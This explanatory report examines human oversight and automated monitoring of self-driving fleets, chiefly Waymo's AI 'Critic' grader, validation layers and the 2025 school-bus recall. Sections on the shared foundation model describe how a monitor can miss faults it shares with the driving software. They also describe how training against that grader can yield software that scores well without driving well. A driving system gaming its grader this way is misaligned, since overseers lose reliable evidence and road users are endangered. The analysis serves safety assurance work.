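# Human oversight and automated monitoring in the safety assurance of self-driving vehicles

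## How a driverless car is judged safe, and who does the judging

A driverless car drives itself on the road without a human driver, either on board or remote. Several companies run such cars as taxis. The largest in the United States is Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix, Arizona. That month it also published *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations*, which was, according to the company, the first published account of how a business decides that such a service is safe enough to run. Waymo had developed its own method for making that decision because no universally accepted one existed. The company that builds the cars therefore also gathers the evidence about their safety and is the first to judge whether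 they are safe enough.

### What changes when no driver can take over

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all the driving. Driving includes steering, braking, watching the road, recognizing what is on it, planning maneuvers and signaling, but not choosing the destination. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels. Waymo's system is at Level 4, which means that within set conditions it does all the driving and also handles its own failures. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), Waymo's own description of its method, states that the system therefore may not rely on a human to step in.

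A cruise control that sometimes brakes too late is tolerable because the driver corrects it. Operators in test fleets do the same. Along with its framework, Waymo released records of 6.1 million miles that its cars had driven in Arizona in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, and of 65,000 miles with no one at the wheel. The company counted every collision, however slight, and every occasion on which an operator had taken over and a simulation indicated that the car would otherwise have hit something. Without an operator, no one can take over to prevent a crash, so the judgments a driver makes second by second have to be made beforehand, on evidence.

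It also has to be repeated for each release, which is a specific version of the driving software, on a specific vehicle, that a company puts forward for use on the road. Approval of one release does not carry over to the next, because a change that makes a car wait longer for pedestrians might also make it hesitate in the middle of a junction. Engineers call it a regression when behavior that used to be correct becomes faulty. Favarò and colleagues also tie each readiness review to a vehicle, a way of operating it, a set of driving conditions and a planned scale of deployment. They treat the result as a prediction, which driving on the road then confirms or refutes.

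Severe crashes are so rare that a new software release would have to carry the public for weeks before its own record of them could show that it was safer than a typical human driver. In June 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta, over which a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injury. Waymo's cars had none. But cars exactly as dangerous as that driver would still have no such crashes about 30 percent of the time (e^−1.2 ≈ 0.30). To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the cars would have to drive some 13.5 million miles without a severe crash, a distance over which the human driver would have about three. Waymo's whole fleet takes about three weeks to drive that far. Milder crashes are more common, so evidence about them accumulates faster, and in Atlanta the reductions in airbag and injury crashes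 were already statistically significant.

The company's overall record is far stronger. Waymo (2026) reported 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, with 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its human benchmark. This is good evidence about the safety of its past releases as a whole, but weaker evidence about the safety of the next one.

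### The basic terms

Five terms recur in everything that follows, and an outdoor public swimming pool can illustrate all of them.

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which engineers have designed an ADS to work, such as road types, weather and speeds. A regulator can still keep a car off roads that its ODD includes.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place, where risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. For example, a swimmer can still drown in a pool that has lifeguards, depth markings and rough tiles.

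The industry and its regulators define "safe" as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning that the residual risk is low enough to be acceptable. ISO 26262, an international standard for vehicle electronics, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts", which no instrument can measure. Engineers can measure how often a car passes too close to a cyclist, but somebody must decide how much of that risk the public should have to bear and set a numerical limit before software can test anything against it. Favarò and colleagues want such limits both for rates across the fleet and for single events, since a good average can conceal one situation that the cars handle badly.

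A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a pool manager who wants to host school lessons might give the town council a file claiming that no child will ever be out of a lifeguard's sight, with a staff schedule and a plan of the sight lines as evidence. The same file would not justify a midnight party. Waymo's case has to address hazards in the car's design (a blind spot between sensors), in its driving (passing too close to other road users) and in the surrounding service (an intruder getting into the car). People who write safety cases can be tempted to collect only evidence that favors the system. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer publication of their method as a partial remedy, but it helps very little because they did not publish the results.

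A safety management system is a company's rules, roles and routines for finding and controlling safety risks. At a swimming pool, for example, it would include the chlorine test, the incident book and the rule about who may order everyone out of the water. Waymo's includes internal audits and regular checks on whether its safety measures work.

### The cycle, and where people enter it

Cars in service record their driving, and software searches the records for poor behavior. At Waymo, AI models that the company calls the Critic grade the driving. Engineers then prepare a fix and run the changed software in simulation, on the situation that went wrong and on many others, to see whether the change has removed the fault and whether it has caused new ones. The results go to the deployment gate, the review that a release must pass before it may drive on public roads without a driver. A release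 that passes goes out in phases. Monitoring compares its driving on the road with the targets that the reviewers relied on, and any shortfall leads to another round of fixes and testing.

People enter at six points:

- They set the targets. Somebody has to choose what to measure and what value is good enough, and Waymo sorts these choices under twelve criteria.
- They approve releases. Webb, Smith and colleagues, in *Waymo's safety methodologies and safety readiness determinations*, the 2020 paper behind the framework, describe an ordered examination of test results combined with "careful safety and engineering judgment". A group of Waymo staff called the Safety Board helps to resolve safety issues.
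- They give remote assistance. When the ADS sends a request from the road, a person elsewhere supplies information or advice.
- They report concerns. Waymo's field safety program, which collects and acts on safety concerns from cars in service, takes them from employees, riders and the public.
- They audit. Staff and outside assessors check whether the company follows its own process, and the safety case itself comes up for periodic review.
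- They regulate. Public officials grant permits, investigate incidents and can restrict or halt a service.

Most human oversight of driverless cars happens away from any particular car. Only the remote assistant deals with a vehicle while it is on the road, which is one reason arguments about human oversight often turn into arguments about remote assistants.

### Three meanings of "human oversight"

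Supervising a car in real time means watching the road with the power to brake or steer before harm occurs, as the operator in a test car does. Reviewing evidence about a fleet means studying crash rates, simulation results and flagged incidents from thousands of cars and judging the pattern, perhaps weeks after the driving took place. Someone with the authority to stop a fleet may never have watched a trip. A company can have plenty of one kind of oversight and very little of another.

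In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo says its remote assistance agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They respond when the automated driving system (ADS) requests information, and the ADS may use their advice or reject it. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer and longtime critic of the industry, rejects this framing in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026). He maintains that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and the assistant together are acceptably safe. "Driver" overstates the role of someone whose advice the car can ignore, but the car and assistant can still be judged together, whatever the assistant is called. Waymo's own staff take a similar view, as the safety case by Favarò and colleagues covers the whole ride-hailing service, including remote assistance. Senator Markey's office (2026), which questioned seven companies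 about remote assistance, adds that it needs much stricter safeguards in a car with no safety driver than in one with a human backup at the wheel.

A dispute in California shows how the three kinds of oversight can operate separately. In November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after, among other incidents, three of them entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department acted on "recurring incursions", although Waymo had already taken corrective measures. The officials had not been supervising the cars, but they had the authority to stop them and used it to close off freeways, which Waymo had included in the ODD. Waymo also used its own authority to temporarily restrict freeway driving in its other markets. To return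 to California's freeways, the company must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes, which requires a review of evidence. In the meantime, it plans to keep testing there under the real-time supervision of a trained specialist in the car.

### How much driving there is to watch

Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and intends to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gives an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The service covered 15 US cities, and the company planned to add 15 more next (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo said it drove more than 4 million miles a week in June. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) gives a slightly lower rate of 50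 million miles a quarter.

Tesla, Waymo's best-known American rival, has a much smaller robotaxi service. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 Tesla robotaxis in early December 2026, most of them in Texas and Florida. Tesla's total of 10 million miles equals about two and a half weeks of Waymo's driving, and the company did not make clear whether the total includes miles with a human supervisor. Amazon's Zoox and, in China, Baidu also run driverless taxis.

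If Waymo's cars average 20 miles an hour, the four million miles they drive each week take 200,000 hours. Giving each moving car its own watcher would then require 5,000 people working 40 hours a week. A fleet of 20,000 cars, used as heavily, would need 25,000 people. In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time, or one for every 43 cars.

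People review some of the driving when cars request help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported in March that none of the seven companies Senator Markey questioned disclosed how often this happens, but California's regulator has since published figures for Waymo. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds 161,824 remote assistance stops in 33.3 million miles from July to September, or about one every 200 miles. Those stops are a poor sample of the fleet's mistakes, though, because a system that misreads a scene without detecting a problem has nothing to trigger a request.

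People could watch a random sample instead. Reviewing 1 percent of the driving would take about 50 full-time staff, which Waymo could easily afford. But a dangerous fault that occurs once in a million miles would happen about four times a week across the fleet, and the reviewers could expect to see it once every 25 weeks.

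## How software finds problems in a fleet's driving

Software, unlike human reviewers, can check every mile a fleet drives, both during the drive and afterward. In the car, it has a fraction of a second to check each planned movement before the car makes it. Afterward, it has time to compare thousands of recorded trips, but it can no longer prevent anything that happened on them.

### Checks inside the car

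Waymo's driving software proposes a trajectory, which is the car's planned path and speed over the next few seconds. A separate program, the onboard validation layer, checks the trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes the layer as an AI-based system that compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision. For example, a trajectory that requires the car to stop from 40 mph within 30 feet should fail, because the tires would need nearly twice the grip that a dry road gives them.

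The check needs a description of the scene. In a pure end-to-end system, a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering commands, and it need not produce a list of nearby objects for a second program to use. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains that the company's model also outputs explicit objects, their attributes and the road layout, so a path can be validated while the car is moving. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios adds that this argument suits a company with a long head start over end-to-end rivals such as Tesla and Wayve. Waymo could strengthen the argument by publishing how often the check rejects a path and how often it lets a bad one through.

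Waymo also calls the layer independent, but says the model that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them. If the layer relies on that model's list of objects, it won't check for a collision with a pedestrian missing from the list. Zoox describes greater separation in *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), an article it wrote that was published by CleanTechnica. It says its collision checker uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether a planned trajectory is safe or whether to intervene.

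A calculation from BMW shows how much a car's safety can depend on whether its sensors fail independently. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) consider three sensors that miss none, one and two of 1,000 pedestrians respectively. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the person. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake about once in 90,000 encounters. But if the two weaker sensors tend to fail in the same scenes, for instance in fog, the rate could approach one in 500.

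Even a fully independent check can enforce only rules that someone can state exactly. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, calls the clear rules in the traffic code that every driver must obey "invariants." It concedes that the code cannot specify how quickly a driver should slow down after another car cuts in. For such choices, Aurora's *AI Alignment* describes a design that proposes many possible behaviors and then ranks them.

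A monitor can also be too strict. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that learns the conditions in which a camera system tends to make mistakes, such as certain weather, street types and times of day. They judge it on both safety and availability (whether the car can still complete its trip), because a monitor that flagged every image as unreliable would be very safe but would never let the car drive.

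### How the Critic grades recorded driving

A lot of poor driving breaks no law and exceeds no physical limit, such as braking late but in time or hesitating at a junction. Waymo runs software called the Critic over its driving logs to find such cases.

Waymo builds the Critic in two stages. Engineers first adapt the company's large general model, which also underlies the driving software and the simulator, to grade driving. The resulting "teacher" models are too big to evaluate hundreds of millions of miles, even in the cloud, so the engineers use their output to train smaller "student" models that give similar answers with much less computation, a technique called distillation. According to Waymo, the students search the logs for interesting or problematic scenes and grade the driving, while the teachers also help to build sets of test scenes automatically. The students can inherit the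 teachers' mistakes. If the teachers rate a rolling stop as acceptable, the students will probably do the same across the whole fleet.

The Critic checks for unsafe driving, traffic violations, rough turns and uncomfortable braking. Outsiders know little beyond these categories. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) assume that companies such as Waymo and Zoox follow a defined process for choosing what their systems should monitor, but they know of none that is public.

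Waymo justifies automating this work by the volume of driving. The Critic covers the millions of miles that the cars drive each week, as well as tens of billions in simulation, which leaves engineers free for the most complex cases. People can watch only a small share of that driving, so software has to review it first, but the volume of driving is not evidence that the software does this well.

Waymo also argues that without a discerning Critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains because the Critic and the driving software are derived from the same model. If that model represents a type of scene badly, the software could drive poorly in it and the Critic could still rate that driving as good.

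### Starting from an event

BMW's monitoring starts from emergency stops, which are much easier to detect than poor driving. Its Personal Pilot L3 works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It is a Level 3 system, so the person in the driver's seat may look away from the road but must take over when the car asks. If the system cannot continue and nobody takes over, the car performs an emergency stop that engineers call a minimal risk maneuver. Werling and colleagues describe a dedicated team that analyzes every one of these maneuvers across the customer fleet, around the clock. If the stops cluster unexpectedly in one region or on one stretch of road, preset criteria require BMW to shut the system down there immediately. They warn that their examples, including this one, sacrifice some realism for clarity, so the actual routine may differ.

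There are three reasons to monitor the fleet even after so much testing. The developers may have overlooked a hazard, road conditions may differ from what they assumed, and the mix of situations may change over time, possibly because of the automated cars themselves.

The car logs each emergency stop, so BMW doesn't need software that can tell good driving from bad. People can review every stop as long as stops are rare. But a car that misjudges a scene with high confidence keeps driving and makes no emergency stop. BMW says its system is operating within expected norms but does not give the number of stops or the distance driven.

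Zoox tracks near misses and breaches of the rules of the road. It also uses machine learning to find rare and safety-critical moments in its logs, then replays them through its latest software. A single event can also prompt a search for similar ones, as one of Zoox's recalls shows. A recall is a manufacturer's formal report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, of a safety defect and its remedy. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn on August 26, 2025, and stopped partly in the opposing lane. Zoox then monitored its field data for similar cases, and by December 5 it had identified 62 unnecessary lane crossings. They had several causes, including double-parked vehicles that the software had mislabeled. The recall covers software going back to March 13, more than five months before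 the August turn.

### Two thousand flags, four real cases

Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, and one dangerous behavior, such as edging into an occupied crosswalk, occurs once per million miles. A detector flags 90 percent of these cases for people to review, along with one false alarm every 2,000 miles. The mileage is roughly Waymo's, and the other numbers are invented.

The behavior then occurs four times a week, and the detector catches 3.6 of those cases on average. It also raises 2,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 560 is real. At five minutes per flag, the review takes about 167 hours a week, or a little over four full-time jobs.

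Any large company can afford that. Keeping the reviewers alert is harder. Someone who reviews 480 clips in a 40-hour week will see fewer than one real case on average, and may well start to dismiss clips out of habit.

Engineers can cut the workload by raising the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a clip. The detector then produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. The table uses invented values for three settings of the same detector.

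| Threshold | Real cases caught | Miles per false alarm | Flags per week | Review hours per week | Real cases missed in 10 weeks (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 500 | 8,004 | 667 | 0.8 |
| Middle | 90% | 2,000 | 2,004 | 167 | 4 |
| High | 60% | 20,000 | 202 | 17 | 16 |

The high threshold may be good enough for a fault that keeps recurring. It catches 2.4 cases a week on average, so the chance that at least one reaches a reviewer in the first week is about 91 percent. Engineers can then search the logs for the rest, as Zoox did. The high threshold is riskier for a behavior that occurs once in 100 million miles. This fleet would produce one case every 25 weeks, so a single miss would delay the discovery by about half a year.

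A second model could also check the flagged clips before a person does. If it discarded 95 percent of the false alarms and kept 95 percent of the real cases, reviewers would have about 103 clips a week to check at the middle threshold, which would take them less than nine hours. Waymo's teacher models seem well suited to this, although the company does not mention using them this way.

Real detectors can do far worse than the invented one. *BATON* (2026) tests models that predict, a few seconds ahead, when a driver will take over from a driver assistance system. When allowed one false alarm per hour of driving, the best model caught only 28 percent of the takeovers. At that rate, a fleet of this size averaging 20 mph would produce 200,000 false alarms a week. The Critic should do much better, because recognizing an event afterwards is easier than predicting it.

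### How accurate the detectors are

Waymo has not published how much poor driving the Critic catches or how often it raises a false alarm. The nearest published figure comes from a related task in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), for which Waymo researchers assembled a public collection of rare road scenes, such as animals or furniture on the road. They ran a combination of fixed rules and AI models over 6,391,012 miles of logs, and the software selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1 percent. Human reviewers then kept 30 percent of that selection and discarded the rest. Reviewing only the software's selection cannot show how many rare scenes it missed. The task was also to find unusual scenes rather than poor driving, and a car may drive well through an unusual scene.

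Detecting a simple maneuver is much easier. *DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset of everyday driving, includes a human audit of the events that software had marked in the logs. For five types of maneuver, including deceleration, between 94.8 and 99.6 percent of the software's detections were correct, but for lane changes only 61.2 percent were. On several Ford models, faulty tracking of the lane lines had made cars appear to drift sideways, an error that a more careful definition of a lane change would not have fixed.

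Judging whether a maneuver was reasonable is harder still. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) collected clips of human driving that had scored badly on a standard set of automated rules, and asked people whether the driving was reasonable in context. They tested several automated judges against those answers on 1,083 samples. Their main measure, the AUC, is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen reasonable clip above a randomly chosen unreasonable one, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. The fixed rules reached 57.7 percent, and two general-purpose AI models, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4, reached 56.6 and 48.6 percent. The team's own system, also called DriveJudge, reached 78.9 percent.

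The fixed rules failed because they didn't account for context. When a driver crossed into the opposite lane to get around a construction zone, the rules heavily penalized the maneuver, although people thought it was reasonable. Vision-language models, which take in both images and text, can recognize a construction zone but are poor at judging exact positions. One that scored clips directly missed a car straying from its lane during a left turn. DriveJudge uses a vision-language model to decide which of seven rules apply to the scene and ordinary code to measure how well the car followed each one. The final score is a weighted average of the results. In a smaller version of the system, a model trained to score clips directly reached 68.7 percent, compared with 78.0 percent with the rules.

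The test was especially hard on the fixed rules because it used only driving that those rules had already penalized. The general-purpose models also have newer successors. But the test was easier than fleet monitoring in another respect, because almost a quarter of its samples showed unreasonable driving, whereas a dangerous behavior in a mature fleet may occur once in a million miles. At that rate, even a much better judge would raise mostly false alarms.

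Automated judges do somewhat better when they only have to choose the better of two possible paths. *DriveCritic* (2025) reports a model that agreed with the human preference 76 percent of the time. On a filtered version of the same test, Sun and colleagues measured 82.8 percent agreement for DriveJudge, so it still disagreed in about one comparison in six. The Critic may be far more accurate than any of these systems because Waymo has much more driving data to train it on, but only Waymo can check its accuracy.

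### Faults that detectors miss

Lowering the threshold brings back cases that looked slightly suspicious to the detector. It does nothing for a fault that looks like good driving.

Software can miss a problem because nobody has defined the behavior as wrong. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, discusses a crash in which a robotaxi injured a child who had appeared from behind a vehicle. The usual models measure how well the car reacts once the child is visible, but not whether it should already have been driving more cautiously where a child might step out. A detector built on such a model would not flag a car that approaches every line of parked vehicles too fast, as long as it brakes well when someone appears.

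A car can also respond too weakly to a hazard. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A program that checks whether cars slow down for hazards would have found nothing wrong. Before a program can flag this error, somebody has to decide that a car must stop when such a road is flooded.

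Other faults stay hidden because the car misreads the scene and its log contains the same error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars that drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. If a grader relies on the car's own description of the scene and that description omits the construction zone, the trip looks like ordinary freeway driving. In its account, Waymo does not say whether software or a person first noticed these events.

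Low confidence is an unreliable warning of such errors because changes in weather or light can make a perception model confidently wrong, as Salvi and colleagues point out. A moving car also can't directly measure how often it misses pedestrians, since it would have to detect the people it missed. Schubert and colleagues suggest indirect signs, such as disagreement among several models looking at the same scene, or darkness, bad weather and high speed. Software that reads the log afterwards can also use what happened next, since a worker whom the car missed at 300 feet may be obvious at 50.

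Sometimes the car's reaction reveals an error. Hard braking, for example, is easy to find in a log. In June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. But Zoox's review, summarized in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), found no other event of the kind, so no pattern in earlier data could have warned the company.

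Some faults become clear only across many trips. In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a release that changed how its software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then classified themselves as blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, though the company only later recognized it as such. Engineers identified the fault in October, when they analyzed why cars were passing stopped school buses more often. Passing a stopped school bus breaks a clear traffic law, the kind of rule that Waymo says its validation layer enforces. The recall report does not mention the layer, so it is unclear whether the layer was in use,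 lacked this rule or misapplied it.

Counting events can also produce false alarms. Suppose a fleet normally makes a certain error twice a week. Chance alone would produce six or more in a week only about 1.7 percent of the time, so six would be a good reason to investigate. But a company that tracked 100 such errors would get a false alarm nearly twice a week. The company also has to think of each category in advance, because software cannot detect a rise in something it does not count. People outside the company may identify a category first, and may have done so with cars passing school buses. Michigan Public (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus in September, and that the Austin school district documented 19 cases of its own.

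## How a fix is made and checked, and what happened with the school bus fix

A flagged clip shows engineers what a car did wrong. They must then change the software so that it handles that situation and every similar one better, without making it worse at anything it already does well. Waymo automates much of this work, including much of the checking. In November 2025 it changed its software to correct a fault that had made its cars drive past stopped school buses. The change passed the company's checks, but the cars kept driving past stopped school buses.

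### From a flagged event to a new release

A car might stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's stop arm, the folding stop sign on its side, is still out. In the cycle Waymo describes, the Critic flags the event and the company generates a better alternative, such as waiting until the arm folds away. The alternative becomes training data for the driving software. Waymo does not explain how it generates these alternatives or whether people check them before training.

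Training adjusts the driving model's numerical parameters until the model tends to choose the better path. These parameters also affect what the car does at crosswalks and junctions, so a change meant for school buses can alter its driving elsewhere. Waymo also trains the model by reinforcement learning, in which the software drives in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for its actions.

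The changed software then goes through closed-loop simulation, in which the other road users react to the simulated car. In a simple replay, they would only repeat what they did when they were recorded. If the real car drove on after three seconds and the changed one waits for 20, the recorded car behind would drive straight through it. In a closed loop, the car behind brakes or perhaps tries to overtake. Waymo's simulator can also change the weather or the time of day in response to a written prompt and generate matching camera and lidar data (lidar measures distances with laser pulses), so one recorded bus stop can supply many tests.

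The Critic grades the simulated driving. Engineers also need regression tests, which run the new release through stored situations that earlier releases handled well, to check whether it handles any of them worse. Waymo's account of the cycle does not describe its regression tests. Waymo says it deploys the changed software only after confirming the absence of unreasonable risk under its safety framework, a decision that belongs to the deployment gate.

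"Verified" means something different at each step, as the school bus example shows.

| Step | What a good result means | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generating better behavior | Waiting for the arm to fold scores higher than driving on | The scoring may reward the wrong thing |
| Retraining | The model chooses to wait in the training scenes | It may fail in scenes that look different |
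| Closed-loop simulation | The simulated car waits while other traffic reacts | Real buses and drivers may look or act differently |
| Grading by the Critic | The Critic finds no poor driving in the runs | The Critic may not recognize the fault |
| Regression tests | No stored situation has become worse | The library may lack the situation that the change spoiled |
| Driving on the road | Cars meet real buses without passing them illegally | Too few encounters, or nobody records the failures |

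### One model in three roles

Waymo's driving software, simulator and Critic share a general model that the company calls its foundation model. Waymo presents this sharing as a strength, and all three can benefit if the model gets better at, for example, recognizing a crossing guard's signals. But a mistake that all three share can also hide a failed fix.

Suppose the changed software still drives past the bus in 10 of 1,000 simulated encounters, and the Critic overlooks one illegal pass in ten. If the Critic's mistakes are unrelated to the car's, it will catch about nine of the ten passes, and the engineers will know that the fix is incomplete. But suppose all ten errors occur because the foundation model misreads the bus's lights when the sun is low behind them. The Critic may then misread the lights too and flag nothing, in which case the engineers would see 1,000 clean runs. Another million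 runs could expose rare errors, but not errors that the Critic shares with the car.

The training method makes this worse because the Critic helps train the driving software and later grades it. Training pushes the software toward whatever the Critic scores highly, including behavior it scores highly by mistake, so the software may score well without driving well. A separate grader that is never used in training would be a better check, but Waymo does not say whether it has one.

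How much this matters depends on what information the grader receives. A simulator places the bus and extends the stop arm, so it has an exact record of both. A grader that can read that record does not have to recognize a bus in an image, and a few lines of ordinary code could check whether the car moved while the arm was out. Waymo says the explicit objects in its foundation model give the Critic "strong verifiable feedback signals", which suggests that Waymo does something similar. That would largely solve the problem for clear rules in simulated scenes. It would not help with driving that no rule covers, and it could not show whether the simulated bus resembled a real one.

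### Whether the simulator resembles the road

Koopman objects in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Engineers use "ground truth" to mean what was really there, as opposed to what a model inferred. Koopman adds that even the best simulators cannot anticipate every random hazard. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser at NHTSA, objects to developers using simulated data both to build their simulators and to validate them. She expects the practice to cause deaths and thinks companies do too little testing to know whether their simulators are good enough.

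Waymo replied by citing its safety record, which then covered 127 million driverless miles on real roads and showed a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. But a car can pass many stopped school buses without hitting anyone, so the crash record could look the same whether or not the school bus fix worked.

Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks and robotaxis, tests its simulator's realism more directly, by comparing how its software drives in the real world with how it drives in simulation. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, says the simulator scored 99.7 percent for realism in this paired test. The real-world drives give the test some ground truth. But Waabi devised the method itself, and a simulator can score high overall even if the real and simulated vehicles do opposite things in a few scenes.

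A paired test also needs a real event to compare with the simulated one. A company can have a van cut in front of its car on a test track, but it can't arrange a tornado. Waymo advertises that its newest simulator can generate rare events such as tornadoes and wandering elephants. Simulation is most useful for rare events like these, but its realism is also hardest to measure for them.

Waymo says its internal benchmarks show the highest level of realism to date. According to Axios, companies other than Waabi do not share comparable measurements. Urtasun argues that developers should have to prove their simulators are realistic before regulators rely on simulated driving tests. Waabi already has a score to show, so it would gain from such a rule, but the argument is sound because a pass in an unrealistic simulator means very little. Waymo accepts that no amount of simulation can reproduce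 every situation its cars meet on the road.

### How many clean trials are enough

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a fault if it includes too few trials. A car that fails at one school bus in 50 still has a 13 percent chance of handling 100 in a row correctly.

By a rule statisticians call the rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. If the car fails with probability p at each encounter, independently of the others, the chance of n clean encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^−pn when p is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. So if the failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of at least one failure in n encounters would be more than about 95 percent.

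If the car handles 100 encounters without a failure, engineers can rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent. To rule out a rate of 1 in 500, they need about 1,500 encounters without a failure. If the car fails once, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of encounters, and they need nearly 2,400 encounters, including the failure, to rule out the same rate.

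A large fleet can collect that many encounters quickly. Waymo cites thousands of school bus encounters a week, according to Education Week (2026). But if 3,000 cars met 3,000 stopped buses a week, a test group of 50 cars would need 30 weeks to meet 1,500. A company that wants to fix a dangerous fault within days therefore has to either rely mainly on simulation or treat the fix's first week on the road as part of the test.

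Simulation can supply 1,500 encounters almost at once, but the rule then bounds the failure rate only in the simulated world. The encounters also have to vary, because if a car fails only when something hides part of the bus, 1,500 versions of a bus on an open road will not reveal the failure.

On the road, a person or an automated system also has to detect the failures. If monitoring catches only 60 percent of illegal passes, a record with no detected failures is weaker evidence, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 500 takes 2,500 encounters without a detected failure. A new release also weakens the evidence, unless the engineers can show that the change does not affect how the car behaves around buses.

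### The school bus fault and the November update

The release dated August 20, 2025 caused some waiting cars to classify themselves as blocking a school bus and move off. Waymo did not deploy it broadly until mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, that feature had not caused this problem before the August release.

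The school bus failure was a clear regression, and Waymo's release tests did not catch it. The tests may have had no scenes of this kind, or too few for a rare failure to appear, or the failure may have appeared and been missed in grading. Waymo's recall report does not establish which of these happened.

On September 22, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm. The Atlanta station WXIA-TV aired video of the incident that month, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 because of the media coverage. The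 agency had one incident on file, but because Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, it judged that there had very probably been others.

Footage from school buses in Austin showed that there had been other incidents. The city's school district installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, School Transportation News reports, and drivers soon began to receive citations for illegal passing. An earlier incident, apparently the one in Atlanta, prompted the district to search its recordings for Waymo cars, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*.

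After Waymo's engineers wrote a correction, the company's Field Safety Committee decided on October 30 to send it out as a hotfix, an urgent change outside the normal release schedule. After what Waymo calls "successful validation", the company installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17. The corrected software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. The update also included other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses.

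On November 5, the first day of the rollout, Waymo wrote to the Austin district about the update. TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the later reply from the district's lawyer, who said the district had documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's letter. She described that letter as an assurance that updates were in place to resolve the issue. In one case, a car drove past a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

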